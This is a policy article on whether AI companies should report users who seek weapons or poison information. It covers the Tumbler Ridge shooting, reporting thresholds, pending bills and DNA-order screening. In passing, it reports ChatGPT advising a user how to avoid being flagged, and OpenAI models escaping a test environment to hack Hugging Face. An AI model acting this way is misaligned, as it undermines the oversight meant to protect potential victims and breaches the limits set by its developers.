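| Law | Duty to report a user? | Duty to report a system failure? | Would it have covered these cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, section 175 | No | No | No |
| Stored Communications Act | No, but allows it in an emergency | No | No |
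| Federal law on child sexual exploitation | Yes, for that crime only | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, mainly after severe harm | No, as far as is known |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, from January 2027 | No, not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | Yes, after a serious incident | Probably not, without a victim |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Yes, if a hosting service suspects a threat to life | No | Possibly, for users in the EU |

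## Should companies have to report such users?

If a law made companies report everyone who asks about poisons or biological weapons, most of the people reported to the police would be innocent. A law that required reports only of credible threats, after a person had checked each case, would be easier to defend. US federal law required neither kind of report when OpenAI banned the users in the Journal's article, so the company decided for itself whom to report.

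Most of the public debate has been about guns because of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker before the shooting but had not reported them.

### Why a ban may not be enough

A banned user can open another account, switch to a different company's chatbot or download an open-weight model. If the company reports the user to law enforcement, investigators can visit the user, get a warrant to search a home or warn an intended victim.

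The police can also combine a conversation with facts a company cannot see. A question about ricin means little by itself, but much more if the person who asked it has threatened a relative or has a record of violence.

Companies also have reasons not to report users. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police. In cases like those the Journal reported, a referral would also have shown the police that ChatGPT had given someone dangerous instructions. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the law should require companies to report violent threats. He told Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that the only people checking these systems are the ones who profit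 from them.

Biosecurity specialists have mostly asked for other measures. Kevin Esvelt wants chatbots to withhold more biological information, and the scientists who signed the June letter to Congress wanted sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Neither position conflicts with a duty to report users, but the loudest calls for such a duty have come from people affected by Tumbler Ridge.

### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

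In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), citing an earlier Wall Street Journal report. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, as Mother Jones (2026) reports, and OpenAI banned the account.

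The user opened a second account. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it has a system for catching banned users who return, but that it found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

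Police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News. OpenAI's reviewers presumably did not know about this history, and the police did not know about the conversations.

OpenAI had a previously scheduled meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting. Seek Your Sounds reports that, according to the province, the company did not mention its concerns about the attacker at the meeting and asked for a police contact only the following day. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, confirming that OpenAI contacted the force after the attack.

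Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes itself if the company did not act very quickly, according to The Logic. OpenAI promised to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and get better at spotting banned users who return.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether the RCMP should see it. That year included the summer of 2025, so a full recheck could have covered any flagged questions from Canadians about poisons and biological weapons. It is unclear whether OpenAI carried one out.

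OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

In September, Mark Follman of Mother Jones published the first public account of what the two ChatGPT accounts contained. They included discussions of firearms and explosives and long fantasies about mass killing, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). ChatGPT sometimes refused to go along, but it also reportedly advised the user on how to avoid another flag. Follman asked whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account, but the company declined to answer his questions.

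By then OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits over the shooting in a federal court in California, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a blog post on the court filings. Victims' families filed seven in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30. The province and the local school board filed the last one together on 21 September.

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, and that their superiors overruled them. The plaintiffs in the 30 complaints filed on 2 September blame Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims,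 arguing that they belong in British Columbia. No court has tested the allegations.

### How far the case applies to biology

The Tumbler Ridge case closely resembles what the Journal found. OpenAI made its decision at about the time people were beginning to ask ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and in both cases it banned users without telling the police. The second account is also good evidence that a ban may not stop a determined person.

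It is less certain that a referral would have saved anyone. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The police might have connected the conversations with their earlier visits and looked more closely at the guns. But they had already intervened once without lasting success, and the warning would have come eight months before the attack.

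The case is also famous because it ended in a shooting. OpenAI may have banned many other people who had similar conversations but never hurt anyone. Those people don't make the news, so this case cannot show how often such conversations lead to violence.

Most questions about biology would give the police less reason to act than the Tumbler Ridge case. That user described violence at length, while someone who asks how a toxin works may have said nothing about hurting anyone. In the Journal's article, the user who asked about ricin and spoke of killing their parents is the closest match to that case and the strongest candidate for a referral.

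The case for earlier reporting is stronger for viruses than for guns. Making a virus would take much longer than getting a gun, so the police would have more time to step in. A pandemic could also kill so many people that weaker evidence would be worth following up. These reasons don't apply to a simple poison.

### Privacy, and people with good reasons to ask

Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes a broad duty to report. He argues that the same rule would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to nearly everything people write. If the threshold were too low, users could face police investigations or worse over private remarks. He accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better than only banning it, but he thinks the company should be judged on its process and whether it followed that process.

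The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, says chat logs hold some of people's most sensitive information and the police should need a warrant to read them. EFF was writing about government demands for data, but a broad duty on companies to report users would have a similar effect, because it would give the police conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

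If people expect to be reported, they may stop asking about poisons even when they have good reasons to ask, as a toxicology student, a crime novelist or a worried parent might. Companies might give scientists trusted access instead, but a novelist has no laboratory to vouch for them. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might also stop discussing them, and then nobody would have a chance to talk them out of violence.

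OpenAI has made a version of this argument. According to Seek Your Sounds, the company says it avoids enforcing its rules too aggressively partly because a visit from the police can be distressing.

A reporting duty might also lead the most careful attackers to switch to a model on their own computer. The duty would still have some use, because not everyone is that careful, as the ricin conversation shows.

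### How many reports would be right?

False alarms are a problem for any filter that looks for something rare, including one that decides which questions a chatbot should refuse. A mistaken report to the police is more serious than a mistaken refusal because it can lead officers to visit someone's home, rather than just leaving that person without an answer.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000,000 people ask alarming questions and 10 of them mean harm. An automated filter catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 people. If the company reported everyone the filter flagged, about one report in 1,100 would be about someone who meant harm.

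Now suppose human reviewers read the flagged conversations first, and they keep 90% of the true cases and remove 99% of the false ones. That would leave about 8 dangerous people and 100 harmless ones, so about 7.5% of the reports would be right.

The law could be narrower still and require a report only if the user had also named a victim. Perhaps 4 of the 8 dangerous people did so, and so did 10 of the 100 harmless ones because they were joking, angry or writing fiction.

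| Whom the company reports | Reports | Dangerous people reported | Dangerous people missed | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the filter flags | 10,009 | 9 | 1 | 0.09% |
| Those left after human review | 108 | 8 | 2 | 7.5% |
| Those left who also named a victim | 14 | 4 | 6 | 29% |

Human review is worth having. Without it, the police would learn of one more dangerous person but would receive about 9,900 more reports, and they might overlook all nine dangerous people among them.

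Choosing between the second and third rules is harder. Under the stricter one, companies would report 90 fewer harmless people but miss four more dangerous ones. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on what the police do with a report. A hundred mistakes may be tolerable if the police start by checking their records and making a phone call, but even ten would be too many if they start with an armed raid. The choice also depends on the danger, because a threshold that suits poisonings may be too strict for someone who appears to be working on a contagious virus.

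The results depend heavily on how many people mean harm, which nobody knows. If one person in a million did, instead of ten, fewer than 1% of the reports would be right even after human review.

Real systems also make both kinds of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a chatbot treated a veiled cry for help as a philosophical question, and it also warns about a surplus of false reports. The analysis concerns suicide, but a person planning a poisoning has more reason to hide the plan than a suicidal person has to hide their distress.

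### Can the government make companies search?

American lawmakers would face a constitutional problem if they required companies to look for dangerous users. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, and the police usually need a warrant to read private messages. The amendment does not restrict a private company that scans its own service for its own reasons, so OpenAI can search conversations and give the police what it finds, if other privacy laws allow it.

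That can change if the government orders the search. Courts may then treat the company as an agent of the government, and scanning everyone's conversations without a warrant could be unconstitutional. A judge might exclude the results from a trial, which could make it harder to convict a poisoner.

Congress dealt with this problem in the law on child sexual exploitation by stating that companies do not have to search for abuse. A weapons law with the same limit would be easier to defend than one that required companies to scan.

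A reporting requirement would also reward companies for monitoring their users less. OpenAI already scans conversations and employs reviewers, so it would have a lot to report. A rival that did neither could comply without reporting anyone. Lawmakers could reduce that advantage by requiring companies to publish how they look for threats.

### What banks, online services and DNA sellers report

Other industries already report their customers, and the three closest examples work very differently.

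American banks must tell the Treasury Department's financial crimes unit about transactions above certain amounts if they suspect a crime. They may not tell the customer, and the law protects them from being sued over a report. Banks and other financial firms file more than four million of these reports a year. A bank can be punished for missing a crime but faces little risk from reporting too much, so it has good reason to report when in doubt.

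AI companies under a similar law would probably do the same, and the results would look like the first row of the table. Conversations are also more sensitive than payments. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that bank customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records, but lower courts have given private messages such as email more protection.

OpenAI says the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children reviews companies' reports of child sexual abuse material and sends them to law enforcement agencies. The company sends the centre hundreds of reports for every referral it makes to the police, although several reports can concern the same user or file.

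That system can handle large numbers of reports partly because the material itself is illegal and software can recognise copies of known images. A question about ricin is usually legal, and software can't assess it by matching it to known cases, so reviewers have to work out what the person intends.

DNA sellers are the closest comparison to the cases in the Journal's article. In non-binding guidance, the US government asks them to check both the customer and the genetic sequence. If an order looks worrying, the seller should ask the customer to explain it, then contact the FBI if the answer doesn't resolve the concern.

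This approach produces far fewer false alarms than a chatbot filter would, because a seller knows who is buying and an order for a dangerous sequence is already a step towards making something. Chatbot companies could copy the follow-up question or invite the user to apply for trusted access. The response might help reviewers tell a scientist from an impostor. But a poisoner who receives a follow-up question could also become more careful.

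### Rules between silence and reporting everyone

Lawmakers could make a company's own threshold for reporting users legally binding. Canada's government proposed something close to this in June 2026. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a new Digital Safety Commission to publish guidelines on when chatbot companies and other online services should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

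That wording leaves out "imminent", the part of OpenAI's threshold least suited to a slow biological project. The ricin conversation would probably qualify, but a plain question about a toxin usually would not. The bill does not require companies to search for harmful content.

Guidelines are weaker than a duty because a company could decide not to follow them. But it would still have to tell the commission what criteria it uses, how many times it notified the police, which forces it notified and in what circumstances. The bill was still under discussion on 2 December, when *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026) covered the privacy commissioner's views on it.

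Bill C-34 would also require a chatbot to break off the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. That could help someone in distress without involving the police, though it would do little to stop someone determined to kill.

A court could create a duty before any legislature does. British Columbia's lawsuit relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case about a therapist whose patient had said he would kill a young woman and later did. California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. Sharma notes that no court has applied that duty to an AI company.

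Even if one did, the duty might cover very few questions about biology. The *Tarasoff* victim was identifiable, as the parents in the ricin conversation would have been, but most people who ask about poisons don't name an intended victim. Telling the police may also not be enough. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go, and nobody warned the woman.

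Another option is a specialist clearing house, modelled on the child protection centre. AI companies would send it their most worrying cases, and biologists and threat assessors would decide which ones the police should see. They could judge better than most police officers whether a question about a virus was ordinary coursework. They could also notice when someone banned by one company started using another's chatbot, which no single company can do.

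The clearing house would need strict rules about what it keeps, because it would hold records on many innocent people who had asked strange questions. It might still face the constitutional problem. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that the child protection centre counted as part of the government under the Fourth Amendment and had carried out a search by opening a user's email.

Governments could instead require companies to keep the conversations of users they ban for violence, so that the police could get them with a warrant if other evidence appeared. Bill C-34 would make social media companies keep some violent content for a year after removing it, but has no matching rule for chatbots. This option would meet the EFF's demand for a warrant. It would help investigators after a suspicious death, but would prevent an attack only if something else had already made the police suspicious.

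The least intrusive option is to make companies publish their criteria and totals without identifying anyone. Geist proposes this as the starting point for any law, and says governments could then write common standards if a company's criteria were too strict. Such disclosure would not have alerted anyone to the user who spoke of killing their parents, but it would have let outsiders question OpenAI's threshold before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

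The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish this share with its total. The company may not know the outcomes unless the police tell it, so a law would have to require reports from both the company and the police. OpenAI could reasonably lower its threshold if most referrals proved justified, but if almost none did, a broader duty to report would mainly add false alarms.

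## What have lawmakers done about it?

No lawmaker or regulator appears to have cited the Journal's article in a hearing, letter or inquiry. OpenAI got a lot of attention from American politicians in the weeks after the article came out, but mostly because two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. None of the main bills now before Congress would have made OpenAI tell the police about the users it banned.

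California and the White House adopted new rules that autumn for companies that sell synthetic DNA, to help prevent biological attacks. But most of the people in the Journal's article were asking about poisons, which generally don't require synthetic DNA.

### Why Congress was asking about something else

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July 2026, days before the Journal's article.

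On 10 August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. They also wanted congressional hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, who led the effort, was not satisfied with the companies' replies (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

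In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) responded to New York Times reporting on the breach. A day later, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models' risks. Both senators cited Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated the breach extensively and published a detailed report.

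Campaigners had the same priorities. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged the Senate to pass binding safety standards and require independent audits. In their letter, they cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts, but not the questions about biological weapons.

In June, several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about its customers' safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). The Journal's article came out in July, so it cannot have prompted the subpoena.

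The most likely place for the article to have come up was a House hearing on biosecurity on 16 September. The witnesses included Gigi Gronvall, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. However, the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's official page for the hearing, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*, does not mention the Journal or ChatGPT.

The Hugging Face incident probably got more attention because it was easier to investigate. It had a named victim, and OpenAI had confirmed what happened. The Journal's findings came largely from unnamed people, and nobody had identified a victim.

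Senate talks about a broader AI law did cover biological weapons. Republican Senator Ted Cruz wrote that he was working with Majority Leader John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would have required developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block some unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

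### Bills that came before the article

Congress already had several relevant bills when the Journal published its findings. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies to report an incident within seven days, or within 48 hours in the most serious cases, but it does not cover referrals.

House lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days before the article, in direct response to the Hugging Face incident. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. According to Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), companies would also have to report certain incidents to the department and preserve technical records for investigators. A company that defied a shutdown order could be penalized up to $20 million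 a day.

One part of the bill would require companies to be able to cut off a user's access and suspend risky accounts. OpenAI's bans show that it could already do this. The summary on Lieu's site mentions no duty to tell the police which users a company has suspended.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act on the same day. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements. Larger developers would have had stricter obligations.

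There is no sign that Congress has passed any of these bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The three proposals of December 2026

By December, members of Congress had proposed stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would leave stronger state laws in place, although the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act had wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

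The proposals differ in how much they would demand of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

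Such rules might have changed ChatGPT's answers. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, government evaluators could have asked GPT-5 about toxins before its release and found any unsafe answers. But they could have demanded improvements only if the safety standards covered such answers, and nobody has written those standards yet. A regulator concerned mainly with catastrophes might leave poisons out of the standards, because poisons rarely kill many people at once.

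The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That provision fits the Hugging Face breach well, but it fits a chatbot's answer less obviously, because a person would have to decide to hurt someone with it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until about July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the act's biggest problem.

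As they describe the proposals, none covers what a company should do after it finds and bans a dangerous user.

### How companies screen DNA orders

The bills most closely related to biological weapons regulate laboratory materials rather than chatbots. Scientists often order custom-made DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA from chemical ingredients and mails it to them. A researcher might use the DNA to study a disease or develop a vaccine, but the same service could help someone make a dangerous virus.

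Screening happens before the company fills the order. Software first compares the requested sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most research doesn't involve these sequences, so most orders should pass.

If the software finds a match, the seller asks the customer to explain the order, and reports it to the authorities if doubts remain. The seller also keeps a record of the sale.

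Some laboratories have a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on site. Checking orders at DNA companies would miss DNA made this way, so newer rules also cover the machines.

Many American companies already screen orders voluntarily. The June 2026 letter to Congress asked for a law requiring all of them to. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress organised the letter.

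### Why guard materials instead of information?

The letter's main argument was that AI may soon make it much easier to learn how to make a biological weapon. If so, the difficulty of getting the materials will matter more. A DNA seller can refuse a suspicious order whether the customer learned from ChatGPT, a textbook or a model running on a home computer, while OpenAI's safeguards apply only to its own products.

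Screening also interferes less with ordinary research than a strict chatbot does, because a DNA seller needs to question only customers whose orders look dangerous.

Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the proposal's momentum partly to a rare agreement between both parties and the companies that would have to follow the rules. Sellers that run the checks have a commercial reason to want a law, because they now compete with firms that save money by skipping them.

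AI companies have their own reason to like screening, since most of the work would fall on someone else. That doesn't make it a bad policy, but their support for it is not evidence that they would accept equally strict rules for chatbots.

The main federal proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify customers. Auditors would test the sellers at random, partly by red-teaming them. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000.

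The bill would also create a way to detect suspicious orders spread across several sellers, which no company could notice by itself. It would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States, including foreign companies. Hopkins thinks American requirements like these could spread screening abroad, because foreign sellers would not want to lose American customers.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill and noted that many leading American firms already follow such standards. Senator Tom Cotton lists the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's endorsers. Neither the bill nor a similar one in the House had passed by mid-November.

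### What the White House and California adopted

On 5 November, without waiting for Congress, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified sellers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that certified sellers must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.

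Companies that provide the screening must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A benchtop synthesizer must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework and will not take full effect until October 2027. A presidential order had set a deadline of August 2025, and the White House issued the policy 15 months late. The policy was not a response to the Journal's article, because the deadline came before the article was published.

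California's AB 1864 is stricter in that its rules apply regardless of federal funding. It covers companies that make synthetic DNA in California or sell it to customers there, and manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers. The bill was already moving through the legislature when the article appeared. As of June, Anthropic supported it and the state Senate Judiciary Committee had received no opposition, according to the committee's analysis, *AB 1864* (2026).

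Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2021, partly because he doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach, but he signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), which reproduces the final text. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues.

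AB 1864, now law in California, turns the 2024 federal framework's recommendations into requirements. These include reporting suspicious orders, so the law can make a company report a customer over a possible biological weapon, but only if the company sells DNA or DNA-making equipment. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes a bill, apparently AB 1864, that would make AI models follow federal screening standards. AB 1864 contains no such requirement.

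The law is also tied to the September 2024 version of the framework, which the White House has now replaced. California will not adopt later federal changes unless its legislature amends the law. A seller with customers in California and at federally funded laboratories may therefore have to follow two sets of rules. Some of the framework's later requirements will not apply in California until October 2027.

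### The limits of screening

Screening DNA orders would rarely stop a poisoner, because few poisoners would need to order DNA. The list of dangerous sequences covers some toxins, so screening could catch someone who ordered the DNA for one of them.

Screening is more useful against a person trying to make or modify a virus, but the federal policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Sellers may choose to screen all customers, but NTI points out that those serving only private buyers have little reason to pay for it. A future president could change the policy without asking Congress.

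Screening also depends on a good list and reliable software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would test the software, and NTI wants Congress to have it include AI-designed sequences in those tests. Hopkins adds that rules could become outdated as the technology changes, and that regulated companies might gain too much influence over the rules.

### Would any of these measures have required a referral?

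None of the main American measures would have required OpenAI to refer the people it banned. They regulate AI systems or laboratory materials, not what a chatbot company does when a user asks for help with a weapon.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not known to have passed | System failures |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not known to have passed | System failures and emergency shutdowns |
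| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Evaluation of advanced models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval of advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing and safety standards |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Proposed | Laboratory materials |
| White House screening policy | Adopted, with full effect from October 2027 | Laboratory materials for federally funded buyers |
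| California's AB 1864 | Signed into law | Laboratory materials made or sold in California |

In the case of the user who asked about ricin and spoke of killing their parents, an incident-reporting law might have made OpenAI tell a regulator about the dangerous answer, but only if the law covered answers that had not yet hurt anyone. It would not necessarily have made OpenAI report the user. Stronger testing before release might have prevented the answer, but would not have warned the parents. Rules for DNA sellers would not have helped, because the user would never have dealt with one.

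Canada's Bill C-34 comes closer, but its guidelines on notifying the police would not be binding, so it would not have required a referral either.

American states are considering many other chatbot laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills in 37 states and has a category for harm to others. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, has a provision in that category. Such a provision need not create a duty to call the police, but with so many bills, at least one may well include that duty.
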